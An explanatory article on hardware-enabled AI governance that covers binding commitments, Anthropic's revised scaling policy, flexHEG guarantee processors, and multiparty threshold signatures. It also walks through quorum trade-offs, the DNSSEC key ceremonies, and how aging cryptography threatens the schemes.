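# Credibility of Binding Commitments in Hardware-Based AI Governance

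## What makes a promise about AI chips binding

Hardware-based AI governance is a set of proposals for building rules about AI development into the machines that carry it out. Companies train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic these models require. Data centres use them by the thousand. Anyone who obtains data, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it, but chips are physical objects, a large cluster of them is hard to hide, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes chips a particularly effective place to apply rules.

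Many of these proposals aim to control others, such as foreign buyers of exported chips. A smaller group would let a state or company restrict itself. Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Either could break a purely written agreement by training one, but if the chips won't run the job until both governments approve it, a government that wants to cheat must first defeat the chips' controls. A binding commitment, in this sense, is a promise whose maker has given up the technical power to break it, or has shared that power with others.

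Binding and credible are different properties of a commitment. A commitment is credible when other parties have good reason to expect its maker to keep it, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. Outsiders might doubt a commitment even if a chip fully prevents its owner from breaking it, because they cannot inspect the chip or suspect that the owner has a second, secret stock. A promise with no technical lock can still be credible if others would notice a breach quickly and impose serious consequences. No state or company has deployed a hardware-based scheme of this kind, so the case for it starts from theory.

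### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight at all. Both sides lose something in war, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which such a settlement exists but at least one side would have an incentive to break it later. Because the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, they foresee this and reject the settlement.

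He uses the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face the other in an open gunfight. Both would therefore prefer a bargain to leave each other alone over fighting, but without a sheriff they may never get one. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation between people who distrust each other, but they don't help here because the one who is betrayed may not be alive for the next round.

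The same point can be put in numbers. Let states A and B divide something worth 1, with A receiving the share *x*. If A attacks first, it wins with probability *p_f*; if B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability *p_s*. War costs A the amount *c_A* and costs B the amount *c_B*. State A keeps the peace only if *x* > *p_f* − *c_A*, and B only if *x* < *p_s* + *c_B*. A share that satisfies both exists only when

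*p_f* − *p_s* < *c_A* + *c_B*,

that is, when the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined cost of war. Take costs of 0.1 each. If A wins 55% of the time when it attacks first and 45% when it attacks second, any share between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Change those odds to 70% and 30%, and A wants more than 0.6 while B will leave it less than 0.4. No division is stable, even though an even split would still leave both better off than a war at even odds.

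Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason that way. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. He applied similar reasoning to preventive war, where a declining state fears what a rising state will do once it is stronger, and the rising state has no way to commit itself in advance.

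Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in AI in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. States hesitate to restrict their own developers without assurance that rivals are doing the same. If AI speeds up AI research, a state that cheats on an agreement might pull so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it, and a rival that fears this could take military action first. How well the analogy fits depends on how much a head start in AI is worth and how fast it grows, which nobody has measured. If the advantage is modest or slow to arrive, the inequality above holds and an ordinary agreement can survive. If it is large, someone has to reduce the gain from cheating or make cheating impossible.

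### A promise its maker could revise

Companies face the problem too. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on if-then commitments. If a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, the company would add stricter safeguards, and if it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without the commitment to pause.

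Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list for the whole industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results were not enough to call it high. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to build some of the higher-level safeguards alone.

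Anthropic still makes a few conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, it will delay work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay work if necessary to match its competitors' safety standard, provided all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments too. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

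Critics read the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with announcing the change openly but argued that people had relied on the old commitments, and that dropping them made later coordination harder between laboratories and with governments. The same post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP", but granted that readers could easily have thought otherwise.

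The older texts support Karnofsky's account of the wording. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version, where it covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version extended it to cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they support the change because they consider a commitment the company would not have honoured worse than a frank statement of its limits. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

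Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without the agreement of any competitor, customer or government. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

To hold, Anthropic's pledge to pause would have needed a restriction that the board could not lift by itself, and probably the same restriction on the company's rivals. But hardware would also have enforced the pledge's thresholds even if they were as poorly drawn as Anthropic came to think.

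### Keys, signatures and licences

A chip's behaviour depends heavily on its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its parts. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change that behaviour, so much of the problem of binding a chip is controlling who can replace its firmware.

Engineers already control this with cryptographic keys. A key pair is two large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, such as a firmware file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

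Secure boot checks the firmware's signature when a device starts. The manufacturer stores a public key in the chip where later software cannot overwrite it, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. The manufacturer normally signs the firmware for a commercial chip. A shared arrangement would require signatures from several parties, or one threshold signature that they can only make together.

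In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement of which firmware and settings it is running, and a remote party can check that statement. An operating licence is a signed permit with an expiry date. The chip stops or slows down if it doesn't have a current one.

Some of this equipment is on sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, describes Nvidia's H100 chip as having keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and remote attestation. Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share cloud computers. Securing chips against a government that owns them and has time to take them apart is much harder, and Ansari judges the gap between the two standards to be substantial, though narrowing. If someone later finds a weakness in cryptography that is fixed in silicon, the hardware may also have to be replaced.

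Licences exist mostly as designs. In one that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits across the chip each have a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. A new licence tops up the allowance. If it reaches zero, the circuit halts the logic it controls and the chip fails. A proposal from the research organisation RAND would instead cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Both rely on expiry rather than an "off" command, which the owner could block because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the device. The owner could also block a renewal, but the licence would then expire and the chip would stop or slow down.

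### Proving, blocking and asking permission

Petrie and colleagues propose to combine these parts in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small, openly documented computer called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. A flexHEG could support a promise in three different ways.

Guarantee processors could prove what the owner of the chips ran. Each would issue signed receipts for its share of a job, and the processors would combine these into a single claim, for example that a given model took less than a stated amount of computation to train. The verifier would learn nothing beyond that claim. With enough receipts, an owner could also prove that it did not carry out a forbidden training run, by showing that other work accounts for the full capacity of its data centres. The owner could still break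 the promise, but it would then be unable to show a record of compliance.

The guarantee processor could also enforce a ruleset in the firmware by stopping any forbidden operation, such as one that would take a training run over the limit. Petrie and colleagues use "binding commitment" in a narrower sense for the voluntary form, in which owners place their own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period, cannot lift it early, and can prove to others that it is in place. Participants could promise to renew well before the period ends, so that a failure to renew serves as a warning. A state that can manufacture chips could still leave the agreement gradually by going back to making ones without the guarantee processor.

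Alternatively, the chip could require outside permission to run, either a licence for a set period or a signature for one particular training run. The authority that grants permission can consider things the chip cannot detect, such as the result of an audit, but it can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If one government alone issues the licences, the arrangement binds the chip's owner but not that government, so it does little to reassure anyone who doubts the government. Requiring several governments to sign would address this, because none of them could grant permission alone.

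None of these methods works for promises about the purpose of a computation. The computation that finds a security flaw looks the same whether the person running it intends to fix the flaw or exploit it.

### From a shared start switch to flexHEG

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed that several parties share control of a metaphorical "start switch" for large training runs. Chips would begin work only once all the required parties had cryptographically signed the job. They compared this to permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon locked until more than one authorised person acts. They wrote that shared control might stop a reckless actor, but it would also give great power to everyone with a veto, and those voting would need to know sensitive details of the run. They called such technical enforcement "highly speculative" and thought multiparty control might be justified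 only in extreme scenarios.

The flexHEG *Memo* (August 2024) set a more ambitious goal, that no player should have "the technical option of unilaterally violating" the agreed rules. It argued that penalties after the fact may be worthless if the violation is a catastrophe. It expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a concerted research effort. The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, developed the concept into a design in which a quorum of parties would have to sign each firmware update. They also reported that work had begun on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, which they did not claim would meet the full security requirements.

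David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originally proposed chips that would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves, report to nobody, and limit what any future ruleset could contain. By April 2025, when the first of three longer reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency appeared, he and his coauthors judged key parts of that vision infeasible, at least for early versions. They doubted that the technology could earn the necessary trust before it was widely used, and they thought a binding international ruleset might conflict with national sovereignty and even be less stable than an agreement based mainly on verification. They therefore treated chips that only prove compliance as a major alternative to chips that enforce it. In 2026, commenting on Anthropic's change of policy in remarks that thezvi reproduces, Dalrymple said that a multilateral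 agreement to contain an AI "intelligence explosion" was no longer plausible.

The engineering is at an early stage. In April 2026 Ansari rated multiparty cryptographic control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, which covers concepts with no clear path to implementation, and wrote that "No prototype exists". Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and relied on published work, so the rating would miss anything a company or government has built in private. Ansari rated flexible guarantees used for verification, and hardware off-switches, one grade higher, as plausible but in need of research. Ansari also lists open questions about multiparty control, including who should hold the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what the chip should do when a signatory does not reply.

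## How jointly held keys control a chip

Suppose five governments agree to lower the limit on the size of training runs their chips will carry out. The ruleset in each chip's guarantee processor still contains the old limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a new ruleset could reach the chips when the change needs signatures from any *k* of *n* named parties, called approvers.

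### From a proposed rule to a running chip

Engineers first write the new limit into firmware and compile it into a single file. Each approver then has to confirm that the file does what the negotiators agreed. The surest way is for the approver to compile the published source code itself and check that the result matches the engineers' file exactly.

The design then uses a hash function, SHA-256, to condense the file into a 256-bit number called its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing the whole file. Each approver that agrees to the change signs the hash with its own private key.

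It would keep that key off the internet. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this in a system for signing safety rules that an AI driving a car cannot override. The signing computer stays offline and is switched on only for signing, and the private key is kept in a USB device with its own cryptographic chip.

The owner of the AI chip can receive the file and its signatures by any route, even on a disk carried into the building, because altering the file would invalidate the signatures. The guarantee processor recomputes the hash and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer that is not on its list of approvers, and any approver it has already counted, so that one state cannot meet the quorum by signing repeatedly. It checks each remaining signature against the public key it holds for that approver. If at least *k* of these signatures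 are valid, the processor accepts the update. Petrie and Aarne outline this check in fewer than thirty lines of code.

An older ruleset still has valid signatures, so the chip also needs rollback protection. Each firmware file has a version number, and the processor rejects any file whose number is lower than the minimum stored in its secure memory.

An owner who dislikes the new limit could refuse to install it. That does little harm if the chip only has to prove what it ran, because its attestation would identify the old ruleset. If the chip is supposed to enforce the new limit, Petrie and Aarne would add an operating licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. For example, if the new ruleset is released as version 12, the next licence requires version 12, and a chip still on version 11 stops working when its current licence expires. With three-month licences, an owner can ignore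 a new rule for up to three months.

Shorter licences close that gap but make more work for operators, especially those who keep their chips off all networks for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licences to these chips through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The chip also needs to measure time in a way its owner can't interfere with. If it counts its own computing cycles instead of using a clock, an owner could leave it idle and save up permitted use for later.

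Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting the expiry date in the firmware itself. Early versions might last a month, so that approvers could force bugs to be fixed quickly, and later ones three months or more. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement in time, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current version.

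The same check works for permissions as well as rules. Sastry and colleagues proposed a "start switch" in which the parties would sign a description of one training run instead of a firmware file.

An update can change the list of approvers, the number *k* of approvals required, and the code that counts them. A quorum that can pass any update can therefore expel a member or lower the threshold for its next decision. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different changes. They suggest a supermajority for updating the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a preset range. Changes to the list of approvers would need at least the higher threshold, and a state worried about expulsion would want a veto over them.

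### Splitting one key among several holders

In this arrangement, called a multisignature, each approver has its own key pair and the chip counts the separate signatures. Alternatively, the whole group can have one key pair and divide the private key among its members, so that the chip receives a single threshold signature. The division relies on a method from Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*.

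Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. To split a secret so that any three holders can recover it, a dealer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point on it. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps all values within a fixed range and ensures that fewer than three points reveal nothing about the secret.

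Take 13 as the secret, 17 as the prime and

*f*(*x*) = 13 + 4*x* + 2*x*² (modulo 17).

At *x* = 1 the formula gives 19, which leaves a remainder of 2. The shares for holders 1 to 5 are 2, 12, 9, 10 and 15. Any three holders can find *f*(0), the secret, by multiplying each share by a weight that depends only on which holders take part. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 2 − 3 × 12 + 1 × 9 = −21, which equals 13 modulo 17.

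Holders 1, 3 and 5 would use the weights 4, 3 and 11 and get 200, which also leaves 13.

Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret *s*. For holders 1 and 2, rearranging the equation above gives a third share of *s* + 13 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible third share, and all 17 secrets are equally likely. No amount of computing power would help the two holders, because their shares don't contain the missing information. Real keys use the same method but replace 17 with a prime about 77 digits long.

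### Signing without rebuilding the key

If three holders had to bring their shares together for every signature, whoever ran the computer that combined them could copy the key. Threshold signing avoids this because each holder can do its part of the calculation separately.

FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020 and the Internet Research Task Force specified in 2024, does this for a common type called the Schnorr signature. An ordinary Schnorr signer with private key *s* picks a fresh random number *r* and publishes a disguised form of it, *g* raised to the power *r*, where *g* is a public number. Raising *g* to a power is easy, but working back to the power is infeasible at real sizes. A hash of this value, the public key and the message gives a number *c*, the challenge. The signer then computes

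*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*,

and anyone with the public key can check *z* without learning *s*.

This formula uses only addition and multiplication, so a group can compute it in pieces. Let holders 1, 2 and 3 choose the random numbers 4, 9 and 6, and let the challenge be 2. Each holder multiplies the challenge by its weight and its share, then adds its random number. Holder 1 gets 4 + 2 × 3 × 2 = 16. Holder 2 gets 9 − 2 × 3 × 12 = −63, which is 5 modulo 17, and holder 3 gets 6 + 2 × 1 × 9 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The three replies add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17. A single signer with the whole key, 13, and the combined random number, 4 + 9 + 6 = 19, or 2 modulo 17, would have computed 2 + 2 × 13 = 28, also 11 modulo 17. The holders never reconstructed the key, and each share was concealed by a random number that only its holder knew.

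FROST needs two rounds of messages. In the first, each holder publishes two random numbers in disguised form, which it can do before it knows what it will sign. In the second, each holder sends a reply that combines its two numbers using a factor that depends on the message and on everyone else's published values. With only one random number each, a dishonest holder running many signing sessions at once could combine honest replies into a signature on something nobody had approved. A holder can still spoil a session by sending a bad reply, but the others can identify that holder and start again without it.

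These measures protect the key only if nobody knew it to begin with. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the secret because it draws the curve. A dealer that kept a copy of the approvers' key could sign any ruleset by itself, and no chip could distinguish its signatures from the group's.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the five states picks a secret number, draws a random parabola through it, and privately sends every other state one point. Each state then adds the points it receives to the one it kept from its own parabola, and the total is its share of a combined parabola that nobody has ever seen. If the secret numbers are 3, 6, 8, 1 and 12, the group's key is their sum, 30, or 13 modulo 17, but each state knows only its own contribution. The states also publish disguised versions of their parabolas so that each recipient can check its points. In FROST's version,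 every state must prove that it knows its secret number, because otherwise the last to publish could choose a value that cancelled the others and left it in sole control.

### A list of keys or a single key

With separate signatures, anyone who has the update can see who approved it. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party did *not* sign something is much harder, and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key. A FROST signature shows only that some quorum signed, which some governments might prefer. A state accused of approving a rule that harmed a neighbour could not use the signature to clear itself, and its partners could not use it to show that the state had agreed.

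Storing a single key instead of several saves some storage. Five public keys of a common elliptic-curve type take 160 bytes, while five at the highest security level of ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to withstand quantum computers, take about 13 kilobytes. Even 13 kilobytes is a minor obstacle, because the chip can store a 32-byte hash of the list of keys and receive the list itself with each update.

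Compatibility is a better argument for threshold signatures. Many existing chips have a secure-boot system that checks for one signature from one key. A group could produce that signature without any redesign of the chip, provided that it generated the key before the factory put the public half in the chip. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published drafts of its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* in 2023 and 2025, and one class of submissions covers schemes whose output an ordinary verifier will accept.

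The two methods differ most when a signer has to be replaced. With a list, the old quorum signs an update containing the new list. Everyone can read the new list, but a chip that has sat in a warehouse since before the change will still accept the old signers' approvals. With a shared key, the holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new group, and the chips need no update.

Old shares can still be used together after a refresh. Suppose the five holders refresh theirs by adding points from a random curve that passes through zero, say 5*x* + *x*². The shares become 8, 9, 16, 12 and 14, and the first three still give 3 × 8 − 3 × 9 + 16 = 13. One old share mixed with two new ones gives the wrong answer, so a single departing member can't use the share it kept. But if any three holders saved their old shares, those still produce 13, and the chip will accept their signature. The change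 is therefore secure only if enough governments delete their old shares, which they can't easily prove they have done.

A list of separate signatures therefore seems to suit a handful of governments that distrust each other better than threshold signing does. Each state makes its own key, so there is no joint procedure to get wrong, and a change of membership is visible in the firmware. Threshold signing would still be useful within each state, where a government could divide its key among several custodians so that no single official could sign. The chip would still check one signature per state.

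### How many signatures to require

Whichever method the parties choose, any *k* of the *n* parties can impose a rule, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. The group can lose up to *n* − *k* keys and still pass updates. If three of five keys are needed, any three parties can impose a rule, any three can block one, and two keys can be lost. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k* votes as enough to block, which is one too few. If two of the five parties refuse, the other three still form a quorum. The difference matters to any state negotiating for a veto. If seven votes are divided unequally and five are needed to pass a change, a state must hold three to block it alone.

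A higher *k* makes it harder to forge a rule and easier to stall the system. Suppose that each of five signers has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker controls its key, and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when needed. Nobody has measured either figure for a government, so these are only an illustration. If the failures are independent, the chances are:

| Signatures required | Attacker can forge a rule | System cannot pass a rule |
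|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every keyholder to sign makes forgery almost impossible, but nearly one attempted update in four would fail because a keyholder was missing. A failed update is a nuisance if the chips keep running under the current rules, but it could stop every covered data centre in the world if they shut down when their firmware expires.

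Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration addresses this with two quorums. All the approvers must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the old one. In the example, the chance of a forged ruleset stays at 0.00003%, while the chance that the chips shut down for lack of signatures falls to 0.1%. However, three compromised or colluding signers could keep an outdated ruleset in force, and some approvers might agree to a stricter rule and then secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own use.

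These percentages depend heavily on the signers failing independently, which allied states probably would not. Allies buy security equipment from the same suppliers and connect their networks. They may also depend on the same larger power, which could pressure them all at once. Suppose three of the five signers use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it that exposes all three keys. The chance of a forged rule under three of five rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, although each signer is barely less secure. Adding a fourth or fifth ally with the same device would add little protection.

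Availability has the same weakness and a second one. A government that doesn't sign has usually chosen not to, and allies often make that choice together. A failure rate based on lost keys and broken equipment would badly understate how often a quorum fails, because it leaves out political disputes. Choosing which states hold keys therefore depends on political judgment as much as on statistics.

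### A working example: the internet's root key

Since 2010, a quorum has helped protect the DNSSEC root key, one of the most important keys on the internet. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and its DNSSEC extension adds signatures to prevent anyone from inserting a false address. The signatures form a chain that begins with the root key. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, store the public half of that key, much as a governed chip would store its approvers' keys.

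ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, uses the private half about four times a year in public ceremonies at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that is kept in a safe and built to erase its contents if someone opens it. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the technical community in different countries, who hold the keys to deposit boxes containing the credentials needed to activate the module. At least three of them must take part. Participants follow a published script while ICANN streams the event. They approve several months of working keys, which the company Verisign then uses to sign the root of the address system day to day.

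The quorum of three out of seven was chosen for reliability. A ceremony can't go ahead if five officers are missing, and if each officer independently has a 5% chance of being missing, the chance of that is about 0.0006%. If each officer also has a 5% chance of being compromised by an attacker, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.4%. Those three could do little by themselves, because ICANN controls the building, the safes and the module.

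The quorum constrains ICANN less than the number of officers required would imply, because the officers unlock a device that contains the whole key rather than jointly producing a threshold signature. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony was delayed a few days while a locksmith drilled into it. Two months later, when the pandemic stopped most travel, officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff and watched remotely, and the ceremony approved nine months of working keys instead of the usual three. These decisions were sensible and made openly, with the officers' consent, but they show that the custodian of a complete key can get around a quorum when everyone agrees that it should. Rival governments would want to rule that out, and they could do so by keeping separate keys in separate countries.

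Even routine replacement of the root key is slow. ICANN first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned. It had delayed the change because data suggested that too many resolvers had not yet picked up the new key. It generated the next key in April 2024 and scheduled the switch for October 2026. Most resolvers accept a new root key because the old one signs it, and a chip would accept a new list of approvers in the same way. This works only as long as nobody can forge the old key's signature.

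### When the cryptography ages

All these schemes assume that nobody can use a public key to work out the private key or forge its signature. An attacker who can do either for the type of signature the chip accepts can sign for all five approvers, so the size of the quorum no longer matters. Every ruleset and licence the attacker signs will look genuine.

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that cryptography could restrain even an infinitely intelligent AI, as long as the mathematical assumptions behind it hold and the keys stay secret. An attacker would then have to try every possible key, which for a 256-bit key would take far longer than the Earth will last. The part of this argument that greater intelligence threatens is the assumption that no mathematical shortcut would let an attacker avoid that search.

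On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics of some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Chip designers can't tell from the statement whether the elliptic-curve signatures common in hardware are affected.

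Unlike a website, a chip may not be able to change its signature scheme with a software update. In one of the designs Ansari describes, the public keys are stored in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed in the silicon at the factory, and dedicated circuits check signatures using an elliptic-curve method called ECDSA. Nobody can change the keys or the method after manufacture. This suits a binding commitment because no later government can substitute its own key, but it also means the commitment fails if ECDSA is broken.

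The US National Security Agency (NSA) had raised the general problem three days before the joint statement. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency's advisory told operators of national security systems to triage equipment they cannot patch. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an earlier executive order had moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

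In 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG, partly because AI might speed up work on quantum computers. But choosing a newer scheme is not enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no production system was affected.

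In November the company released separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. They include a quantum attack that needs more computation as the scheme is scaled up, but the increase is much slower than experts had expected. CIRG, a group that reviews such discoveries, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes in use, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, but at the highest security level each application can support. It also wants systems that can replace a scheme quickly, and encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics.

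A list of separate signatures suits that advice well. Each approver could sign every update twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a scheme that relies only on hash functions, and the chip would require both. An attacker would then have to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics. Hash-based signatures are large, and some types allow only a limited number per key, but neither drawback matters much for a chip that receives a few updates a year. Threshold signing is harder to protect against quantum computers. FROST depends on elliptic-curve mathematics, which a large quantum computer would break. ML-DSA's signing procedure discards any attempt that might leak the key, and a group would have to make that check without its members revealing their key shares to one another.

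The ability to replace a signature scheme also creates a vulnerability, because whoever can authorise new keys for a chip can take control of it. The approvers must therefore protect that power at least as carefully as the power to change the rules. They must also replace the scheme before an attack on it becomes public. After that, anyone can forge their signatures and install a new list of approvers first. A state that secretly found such an attack could release its own chips from the agreement while its rivals' chips stayed bound by the old rules.

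## The case for rules that states can change only together

In their flexHEG reports, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make the fullest argument for putting AI chips under joint control. They begin by asking who could police an AI agreement between rival powers. They describe the ideal inspector as a third party that could examine each side's data centres, tell the other side only whether its rival was complying, and perhaps enforce the rules. They think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with so much authority. Without one, rivals would have to inspect each other, and each would risk giving away the technology it most wants to protect.

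*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains why nuclear inspection is only a partial model for AI. Inspectors can measure how highly a state has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station, but a finished computation leaves no physical trace on the chip. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce material for one weapon. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because researchers can't reliably predict what a given amount of training will produce.

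The guarantee processor would replace the inspector. States would still need to trust the device, but they could examine its design together, whereas they cannot examine a foreign inspector's loyalties in this way.

Most treaties depend on the threat of punishment, which may be useless after a catastrophe or against a violator that is too far ahead. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that chips that block forbidden jobs also stop people who don't care about punishment. This matters most if a violator can benefit from a breach within weeks, before rivals can notice and respond.

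If governments fixed rules permanently in silicon, most would become outdated because AI changes so quickly. As developers find more efficient methods, a fixed limit on the size of training runs permits increasingly capable models. Research could also show that some large runs are harmless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict large training runs, lets its members change the size limits after it takes effect. States could also build the device with updatable firmware before they agree on what it should enforce. That may matter if, as Ansari warns, the concentration of chipmaking that makes such schemes practical will not last indefinitely.

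How firmly a changeable rule binds depends on the procedure for changing it. Anthropic's pledge to pause was weak because the company could rewrite it alone. Under a flexHEG ruleset, the leading AI power could not lift a limit without signatures from the states behind it. Aarne and Petrie think this could reduce the pressure for preventive war, because a state that is falling behind would have a guaranteed vote on the rules, and so a more lasting say in how others use AI.

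### One update with three blocs

In the basic configuration, the approvers are a small group of major states or blocs. All of them must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the current one before it expires. Aarne and Petrie consider this configuration simple and probably workable.

In this example, the approvers are three blocs, A, B and C. Version 7 of the ruleset limits each training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and expires on 30 June. In April, tests suggest that models close to that size are dangerous, and A proposes a limit of 3 × 10²⁵. The blocs negotiate, each one checks the new firmware, and on 1 June all three sign version 8, which expires on 30 September. Data centres have the rest of June to install it. On 1 July, any chip still running version 7 stops working, even if nobody knows where the chip is.

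If the blocs are still arguing in late June, two of them can sign an extension that keeps version 7 valid for another three months. Owners load the extension onto their chips as they would an update, and the talks continue.

### Where the cycle can fail

Suppose C refuses to sign version 8. A and B can extend version 7, so everyone's chips keep running. But the old limit stays in force however strong the evidence against it, and C is under little pressure to compromise. The veto also covers security repairs, which arrive in the same signed firmware as the rules. If C has found a flaw that lets its own chips bypass the limit, it can block the repair while A and B remain bound. Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make the agreement unacceptable to many key states.

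Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would help only if the chip could identify a repair. Petrie and Aarne's design requires fewer signatures to change a number within an agreed range, and a chip can check that the number is in range. But a chip has no general way to tell a bug fix from a new restriction labelled as one.

The extension exists to prevent a more dangerous veto. If every bloc had to sign the extension too, C could let version 7 expire and stop every governed chip in the world. In the last week of June, it could demand almost anything in return for signing. Its own chips would stop as well, so the threat is hard to believe from a bloc that depends heavily on AI, but easier to believe from one that has few chips or a hidden stock without guarantee processors. The worst case, according to Aarne and Petrie, is a state that has already learned to bypass the controls. It could refuse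 to sign anything and keep its own chips running while its rivals' chips stopped.

Letting fewer blocs sign an extension weakens this threat but makes it easier to cheat. If one signature is enough, A can join the others in signing version 8 and then secretly extend version 7 for a hidden data centre. The chips there would accept the extension, because nothing in it reveals that version 8 exists. Requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder and hostage-taking easier:

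| Signatures needed to extend | Blocs that must refuse to cause a shutdown | Blocs that must collude in a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

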